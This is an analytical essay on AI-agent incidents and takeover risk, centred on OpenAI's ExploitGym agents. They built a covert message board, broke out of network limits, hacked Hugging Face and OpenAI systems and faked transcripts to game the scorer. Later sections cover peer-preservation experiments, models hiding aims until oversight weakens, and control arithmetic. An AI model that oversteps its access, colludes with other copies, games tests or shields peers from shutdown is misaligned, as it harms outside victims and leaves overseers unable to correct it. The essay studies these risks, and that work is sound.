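
The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular fault and is told to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using only that fault. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible.

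From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in parallel, and many ran for several days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The published excerpts replace the size of each agent's budget with words such as "large", so outsiders can't work out how much compute the agents used.

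This fits the claim that developers will run huge numbers of capable agents for their own reasons. But the commercial link is indirect, because OpenAI ran the test to decide what safeguards its models needed and never intended to release the research model.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They were allowed to install software only through an internal store called Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for them.

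### Six weeks of warnings

Agents had been misusing the store since spring. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By May 26, agents were also using it to reach the internet.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
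|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn how much this mattered |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on July 7 |

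Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to OpenAI's decision in June to let the test run despite an alert. The decision is a problem for the view that the owner stays in charge, because OpenAI could have stopped the test. But OpenAI's report doesn't explain why staff let it run, so the decision is poor evidence that commercial pressure was responsible.

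### Five days in July

On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board in the rebuilt store. More than 50 agents were using it within hours. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files.

On July 10, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the company's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server process, they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

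Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, begins at 02:28 UTC on July 9. In that timeline, the agents first took full control of an outside machine at 04:01, more than seven hours before the first case that OpenAI confirmed. The two companies recovered different records, and perhaps neither has the complete sequence of events.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget together. Activity had already fallen sharply by July 13, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

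Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

By then agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Keys that the earlier group had left in the store remained there after that group's runs were ended. On July 19, agents using a different research model found the keys and used them to regain administrator control. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster.

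### What OpenAI gave and what the agents took

| Resource | How the agents got it |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of copies | OpenAI started them |
| Up to several days of running time each | OpenAI set the budgets |
| Use of the software store | OpenAI allowed it, for installing packages |
| A way to talk to each other | They built it inside the store without permission |
| Internet access | They broke through the store's limits |
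| Hugging Face accounts | They used credentials that others had exposed |
| Control of outside servers | They broke in |
| Control of an OpenAI research cluster | They broke in |

OpenAI supplied the copies and the compute, but the agents had to break in to get nearly all of their access, and each break-in could have exposed them. The incident therefore supports only part of the claim that a misaligned system wouldn't need to seize its resources.

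However, having so many copies made the break-ins much easier. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent whose budget was running low handed its notes to another that had the same task and far more time. The second agent then directed hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. A company that starts thousands of copies for separate tasks may therefore end up with one large team if the copies find a way to communicate.

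The agents depended on OpenAI's chips throughout. Nothing in OpenAI's technical report suggests that they copied the model's weights or ran the model anywhere else. Their commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the model produced those commands on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any point by ending the runs. Measuring compute use would not have revealed a problem, because the agents were using computing time that OpenAI had already given them.

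### Passing a test they could already pass

In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Alan Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, said the agent had not really run amok. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argued that there was no rogue agent, only sloppiness by OpenAI, because such systems are built to get around restrictions and hack servers in this test.

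The later reports partly support this, but the agents' motive was odder than the first accounts suggested. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them for cheating. Many of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and received full marks.

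Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The classifiers labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

Newport is right that the goal came from the test, but the instructions limited each agent to one fault in one program, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to do unauthorised harm but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The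 investigators found only three to six agents in all their transcripts that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which is the best evidence that they had a purpose beyond the assigned task. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Even so, the group's main projects were meant to get its members past the same test. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to ruin its own run to raise another agent's score.

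Training helps explain this behaviour. OpenAI later found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the model had sometimes earned reward for them. Serious cases of unauthorised data sharing between agents had also become more common. OpenAI had taught the model to cooperate through an approved tool, and thinks this cooperation spread to other channels.

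At least 20% of the agents studied also showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom wrote about hiding from people. OpenAI says no attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but those logs may differ from the transcripts it gave the investigators.

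The finding about hiding from people is less certain than it sounds. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

### Stopping the agents took nine days

On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and shut down the container service, which gives each agent in training an isolated computer. It also paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored the container service with many more restrictions.

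Removing the research model took longer. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving its family of models. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the model and its derivatives. On July 29 staff found one more version from the same family still in light use and shut that down too. OpenAI could withdraw a model, but it didn't have a complete list of where the model was running. The central halt system described earlier came after this incident.

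OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its newest models intended for release. It says the new security requirements caused great cost and delays to its research. This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some progress after an incident, though it kept part of its research going throughout.

OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved these monitors knowing what the agents had done, so its claim is better evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch something new.

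### Where the chips went

In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the attack, had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. From August 7 it allowed Astra to run only in higher-security environments. In the following week, according to OpenAI's data, the hardware assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it measured fell by 59.2%, while hardware assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the reduction.

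OpenAI gave percentages without the number of chips, but they are enough to work out the proportions. If Astra-class models had A chips and the others had B, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. Per 100 chips before the change, the figures are as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
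| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI therefore took most of Astra's chips away within a week, but the total amount of measured work fell by only about 2%, as the earlier rule for adding copies predicts. When a chip loses its best use, the firm gives it the next best one because an idle chip earns nothing, so a limit on one model mostly moves work elsewhere. A limit on all models reduces total work. The July shutdown affected every model that trained in containers, and it caused a sharp fall in total compute.

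Substitution may not explain the whole increase. The data cover one week, and many teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so other models might have gained chips anyway. Astra's starting point was also unusual because most of its compute between July 20 and August 6 had gone to testing new safeguards.

The figures also don't show whether the risk fell. OpenAI doesn't say which models received the chips. If they went to weaker models in secure environments, OpenAI became safer while using almost as much compute. But some of the work could have moved to models with less oversight, because OpenAI requires monitoring of reasoning during training and tests only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of chips assigned to training also doesn't show how many agents were running or what they could access.

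### The second pause

The September escape involved a single agent on a search task. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI wrote in its incident report that its safety case for this training "assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect a successful attempt. Monitoring did detect it, but the automatic shutdown then failed.

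OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause was much broader than the summer one, though the incident was much smaller, which suggests that the company had become quicker to stop work. The incident also shows that two months of tightening security hadn't closed every gap.

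### Anthropic's cases and the European inquiry

Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its work after incidents of its own and had since resumed most of it under new safeguards.

The models were again running tests without their usual cyber safeguards. In one case an outside company's test environment allowed internet access by mistake, so Axios wrote that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access but did not technically "escape". The Decoder, citing METR, wrote that Anthropic had reported agents escaping from isolated environments to cheat on tasks, so the two outlets may be describing different incidents.

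An agent doesn't have to break anything to reach the internet if a developer's mistake has left access open. But being allowed to use a connection doesn't give it permission to attack the systems it can reach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took actions online that nobody had authorised.

According to Fortune, Anthropic has built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also cut off most outgoing internet traffic, and from April it moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That is a real commercial sacrifice, because those engineers would otherwise have been improving its products.

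Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover these tests. If the act does apply, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than the American state penalties described earlier.

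### Weak containment, working controls

One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The case for that view is that OpenAI supplied the agents, missed or misjudged three sets of warnings, and learned where the agents had been only after the victim had thrown them out. But if the attack was a preview of a takeover, it is hard to explain why the agents were so careless about being caught. They overloaded the store they depended on, left their plans in readable messages, and don't appear to have sought a way to keep running after OpenAI ended their jobs. Lack of ability may be part of the reason, since METR had found in the spring that agents were poor at stealth. The agents may also have been trying only to pass a test, in which case the attack is weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to survive.

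People who trust the owner's control can point out that every agent stopped when its run ended, and that OpenAI withdrew the model and locked up its weights. But they have to explain why none of this happened sooner. The sudden end of many runs on July 12 did most to weaken the attack, but it came eight days before OpenAI knew about the attack, so nobody can have intended it as a defence. Those who trust the owner's control also have to explain why OpenAI would notice in time if a future group of agents avoided causing outages and setting off alarms.

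## Would the extra copies work for the developer or for a misaligned AI's own ends?

OpenAI gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face their compute for a test, and they spent much of it on something else. Most agents don't do this. A developer that starts another thousand copies usually gets a thousand copies' worth of work. Whether it has also strengthened a misaligned system depends on which of three things the copies do:

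- They do the work the developer assigned. A copy that fixes a billing program makes the developer richer and leaves the model no better placed than before.
- They divert some of their compute or access to another purpose, as the July agents did.
- They do exactly what the developer asked and gain influence by doing it. A copy that writes practice tasks for the next model helps decide what that model learns, and a copy that reviews other agents' code decides what gets through.

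Only diversion and influence give a misaligned system resources it could turn to its own use. Diversion involves something like theft and can leave traces, such as a connection to a server unrelated to the job. When a model gains influence, the developer has authorised every step. A well-meaning model would gain the same influence in the same way, so the logs may look identical for both kinds of model.

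### A million workers or one mind

All copies of a model run on the same weights, so if training left a hidden aim in one of them, it is probably in all of them. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies and thinks each has a 1% chance of having such an aim. If the copies were like employees hired separately, about ten would have it, and the other 990 could report them. With shared weights, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the aim and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten either way, but shared weights could leave no copy without the aim to report the others. Shared weights also help the developer, because it can learn about the other copies from a fault it finds in one.

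Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he expects one to five companies to run up to three leading AIs each, with a million copies of each AI. If those AIs were superintelligent, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Even if every copy worked faithfully for its developer, he would still worry about the danger to everyone else, because a handful of executives, or even one, could choose the values that reshape the world. He wants a democratic process to choose those values instead.

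In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei shares Christiano's worry that systems from rival companies could fail together because developers train them in similar ways. He adds that most systems may be built from a few base models because training is so expensive.

There is some evidence that copies of the same model work together more easily than different models do. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which agents played very simple games with partners they hadn't interacted with before. The agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models.

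However, identical weights don't guarantee a common aim. Copies that each want a high score on their own task have separate aims, like runners who each want to win the same race. Christiano expects a model with short-sighted aims to cause small local failures that people would notice and could learn from, such as taking over its own computer for 30 seconds to reward itself. Kokotajlo also finds models that care only about their current score less frightening than models with long-term goals. But the July agents are a reason not to rely on this, since they mostly wanted to pass their own tests and still formed a team.

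### What could keep the copies apart

Amodei also thinks pessimists are wrong to assume that models pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text, and models can behave differently in different circumstances. A copy that a hospital tells to be a careful clerk may therefore behave very differently from one that a security team tells to break into a server.

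*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified between 3.5% and 38.1% of agents' emails as misaligned, depending on the model, for reasons such as false claims and proposals to collude. Even the worst model sent mostly acceptable emails, from the same weights that produced the bad ones. Versions from the same company differed from each other far more than the companies' averages did. The ranking is unreliable because some models sent only a few dozen emails. The results are also better evidence of behaviour than of aims, since a model with dishonest aims could still send mostly honest emails.

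Copies with the same aim would still have to agree on what to do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents often failed to settle on a shared convention in tests that included games where one model played both roles. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and held information that others needed. Some withheld it or sent it late, even though they lost nothing by sending it. Agents that fail to cooperate openly would probably find it even harder to coordinate in secret.

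Communication would help them. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote to his Cold Takes essay that AI systems might open email accounts and write to each other. The July agents communicated without email, using a message board they built themselves. A developer can make this harder by giving each agent a separate workspace, but then loses some of the benefit of having agents work together.

A large group also has more members who might give it away. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing a plot, 1,000 copies have about a 37% chance of keeping it secret, and 10,000 copies have almost no chance. But copies of one model don't make independent choices. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and the investigators found none that alerted a person. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so was less than one in a thousand.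 Perhaps some had no easy way to reach a person, but the attack still gives little reason to expect that one copy will expose the rest.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a rival company's model would be a better informant. The researchers told models about their past dealings with another AI but never asked them to protect it. All eight models tested still misbehaved to protect the other AI in some cases, for example by making deliberate errors or interfering with a shutdown. In some conditions this happened up to 99% of the time, and models did it even for an AI they recognised as uncooperative. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also have been imitating the way people protect each other.

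An AI can shield another from shutdown without sharing its aims, and these results come from experiments rather than ordinary work. Models assigned to check other agents do report problems. Anthropic's automated code reviewers, for example, report bugs, though a bug report doesn't threaten the other agent with shutdown. A developer that relies on a rival's model to monitor its own should test whether the monitor reports serious misbehaviour when the monitored model faces a severe penalty.

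### Less safe without a conspiracy

A group of copies can also do harm without any hidden aim. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

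Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases among 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against getting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer therefore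 can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to read the transcripts and look for the cause. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it would miss patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three differences accounted for 84% of single agents' advantage over teams, which averaged 24 points across models. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, after the human tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. It explained less of the gap in the news task, and the study covered only Claude models.

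Each programmer agent kept to its assignment, which is usually what a developer wants. So when a large group of copies produces a dangerous result, that alone isn't evidence that they share a secret purpose. But the study also gives a second reason to doubt that one copy will expose the rest. An agent may notice another's misbehaviour and ignore it because it is outside its own job.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. Writing down the safety requirements for the whole system and making one agent responsible for them, with the power to change any file, worked most reliably. This is an easy way to prevent carelessness, but it would do much less against a hidden aim, because the agent in charge of safety would run on the same weights as the other agents and probably have the same aim.

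### Cortés's sponsors and an AI developer

Cortés had two main sponsors, the governor of Cuba and the king of Spain. The governor organised his expedition and expected him to explore and trade under the governor's authority. Cortés instead founded a town, sent treasure directly to the king and asked for royal approval. He betrayed the governor but gave the king much of what the king wanted.

| | Cortés's sponsors | An AI developer |
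|---|---|---|
| Does it share the expedition's aim? | The king largely did; the governor did not want a conquest outside his control | It thinks so, but is wrong if the model is misaligned |
| What does it expect in return? | A fifth of the treasure for the king; profit and rank for the governor | Revenue, research and better models |
| How soon does it learn of a betrayal? | After weeks or months, when a ship arrives | After 15 minutes in September 2026 and nine days in July; perhaps never if the model only gains influence |
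| Can it recall what it sent? | Only by force, and the governor's soldiers joined Cortés | Yes, while the copies run on chips it controls |

The developer's position is much stronger in the last two rows, which is a good reason not to expect an AI to repeat Cortés's success by the same means. But the king could have punished Cortés for disobedience and instead made him governor, in 1522, of the land he had conquered. A sponsor that can withdraw its support may still choose not to, because the expedition is delivering so much.

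### When good behaviour pays

A developer supports a model only while the model seems useful and safe. This gives a misaligned model a reason to behave well, but also a reason to hide its aims until the developer can no longer withdraw its support.

Suppose a misaligned model values permanent control at 100, continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 0 (the numbers are invented). If a failed attempt to seize control would get it shut down, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 10%. Below that, the model does better by working honestly, and the developer gets the full benefit of its work. Better oversight keeps the chance of success low, but each new permission may raise it. The model can therefore behave well for years because the developer keeps it running, without becoming any safer to trust with more power.

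A clean record is evidence that a model is safe, but each additional clean year adds less. Suppose the developer starts out thinking that a model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient. If a careless model would certainly have been caught within a year, a year without incidents raises the chance that the model is safe to 89%. The remaining 11% is the chance that it is misaligned and patient, which another clean year doesn't reduce.

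Tests have the same weakness if a model can recognise them. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated, it became more misaligned. This is direct evidence that a model's good behaviour can depend partly on whether it thinks it is being tested, though it doesn't show that the model had a long-term plan.

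As Cotra feared, punishing misbehaviour could teach a model to wait until it can misbehave without being punished. Christiano thinks it might instead teach the model to behave, since either approach would avoid the penalty, and he doesn't know which one training would produce. Cotra also argues that honesty could at best earn as much reward as deception, and only if training never included a situation where deception earned more.

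Waiting is also risky for the model, because developers replace models often. If an opportunity to seize control arises in 5% of months and the developer retires the model after six, a model that waits has only about a 26% chance of getting one. So a model that tries to seize control before it is replaced has to act while its chances are poor, which makes it easier to catch. A model that cared about more than its own survival could instead try to shape its successor, so any influence it has over training is especially important.

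At present, a model that told its trainers it cared only about high scores would get a low score for saying so. Kokotajlo thinks developers should instead reward such a model for its honesty, even by giving it the high scores it wants. This would give models less reason to hide misalignment, but developers would have to avoid teaching them to invent confessions.

### A rough estimate of what a hidden group could use

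The resources that a misaligned model could divert before the developer discovers it are roughly

copies × share with the aim × share able to act unnoticed × time before discovery.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 AI copies, 10% have a misaligned aim, 1% of those can act unnoticed, and discovery takes ten days. Then 30 copies work toward that aim for ten days, a total of 300 copy-days. The 10% might mean that one in ten models in use is misaligned, or that only some instructions bring out the aim. Every input in the table is an assumption, and each row changes only one of them.

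| Input changed | Lower value | Result in copy-days | Higher value | Result in copy-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with the aim | 0% | 0 | 100% | 3,000 |
| Share able to act unnoticed | 0.1% | 30 | 10% | 3,000 |
| Time before discovery | 1 hour | 1.25 | 100 days | 3,000 |

Raising any input tenfold has the same effect, so the number of copies matters no more than the others. A developer that expands from 30,000 copies to 300,000 can cancel the increase by finding misuse in one day instead of ten. The baseline of 30 hidden copies fits METR's finding that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one.

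In practice the inputs affect each other. Suppose each diverted copy has a 1% chance per day of being noticed, and the developer stops all of them once it notices one. Thirty copies would then last about 3.3 days on average and 300 would last about eight hours, so both groups would use about 100 copy-days. On these assumptions, a misaligned model with more copies gets the same total resources before discovery but can use them much faster. That could matter a great deal, because the July agents did their most serious damage at Hugging Face within hours.

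The calculation is less reassuring about influence, because a copy doing its assigned work has little to hide. If the 3,000 copies with the aim worked for 180 days and could steer 1% of their work toward it without anyone noticing, they would put 5,400 copy-days into it. That is 18 times the baseline for diversion, and it requires no break-in. The 1% is a guess, and steering research in a direction that serves the aim may be very hard. Still, a developer can't measure the danger just by looking for stolen compute.

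### Does the argument need hundreds of millions of copies?

Karnofsky imagined a developer running several hundred million copies of a human-level AI, but a company would have trouble absorbing that many workers. If a trading firm suddenly gained a million employees, somebody would have to divide up the work, write job descriptions and stop the newcomers from undoing each other's efforts. Even a brilliant design may need prototypes, factories and regulatory approval before it earns money, and a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach patients. The first developer might have only a year or two before rivals caught up.

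AI systems can do much of the managing, which partly answers this objection. Research also divides into separate experiments more easily than most work does, and developers have time to adapt because the number of copies grows gradually. But Anthropic's 30,000 agents are far too few to show that a company could find useful work for hundreds of millions.

Karnofsky's conclusion could hold with far fewer copies, because he thinks a single escaped AI could copy itself and earn money to pay for more servers. This answers the objection about numbers but makes commercial incentives less important to his case. If a few copies are enough, the developer's main job is to stop them from escaping, which limiting their number won't do.

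Governments might also want the first human-level AI for purposes other than commercial research. If the United States and China saw it as a military necessity, they might have it work on weapons, surveillance or mining, and build secure sites with their own power supplies to protect it from attack. People would then have built, for their own reasons, the kind of protected base that Karnofsky's hostile AI population needs, though they could design it to keep the power supply under their control.

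### Would a misaligned AI do better by trading?

An AI with strange aims might not need to overthrow anybody. A takeover can fail, and an AI that is good at its work could earn a great deal by selling its labor. It would also have a reason to protect property rights, since an AI that helped to rob people might later be robbed by a stronger AI. Very rich AIs might gain little by stealing from people, just as a billionaire gains little by stealing from a minimum-wage worker. They might therefore leave people alone and even support laws that pay people pensions or returns on their investments.

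How well this argument works depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it could either get 1% of the world's resources by lawful trade or attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing. An AI that would be satisfied with 1% should trade, but one whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources should attempt the takeover, because that would get it 50% of the world's resources on average.

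An AI could also obey the law and trade honestly only while the police and courts were strong enough to punish it. AIs that could together overpower people might prefer to divide everything among themselves. If machines eventually do every job better than people, people will have little to trade except what they already own, so their safety will depend on the AIs continuing to respect that ownership.

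Competition could also keep an AI from getting rich. If one AI asked a high price for its work, a company could train another to do it for less. Honest work might then pay less than its defenders expect, though the AI would also have less money to spend on a takeover.

Today's copies can't choose between peaceful trade and concealment, because they don't get paid. When a customer buys an hour of an agent's work, the developer keeps the money and can shut the agent down afterwards. For trade to compete with concealment, somebody would have to offer the AI something it wanted, and the AI would have to believe the offer. Kokotajlo's proposal to reward models that admit their aims would be a small step towards this.
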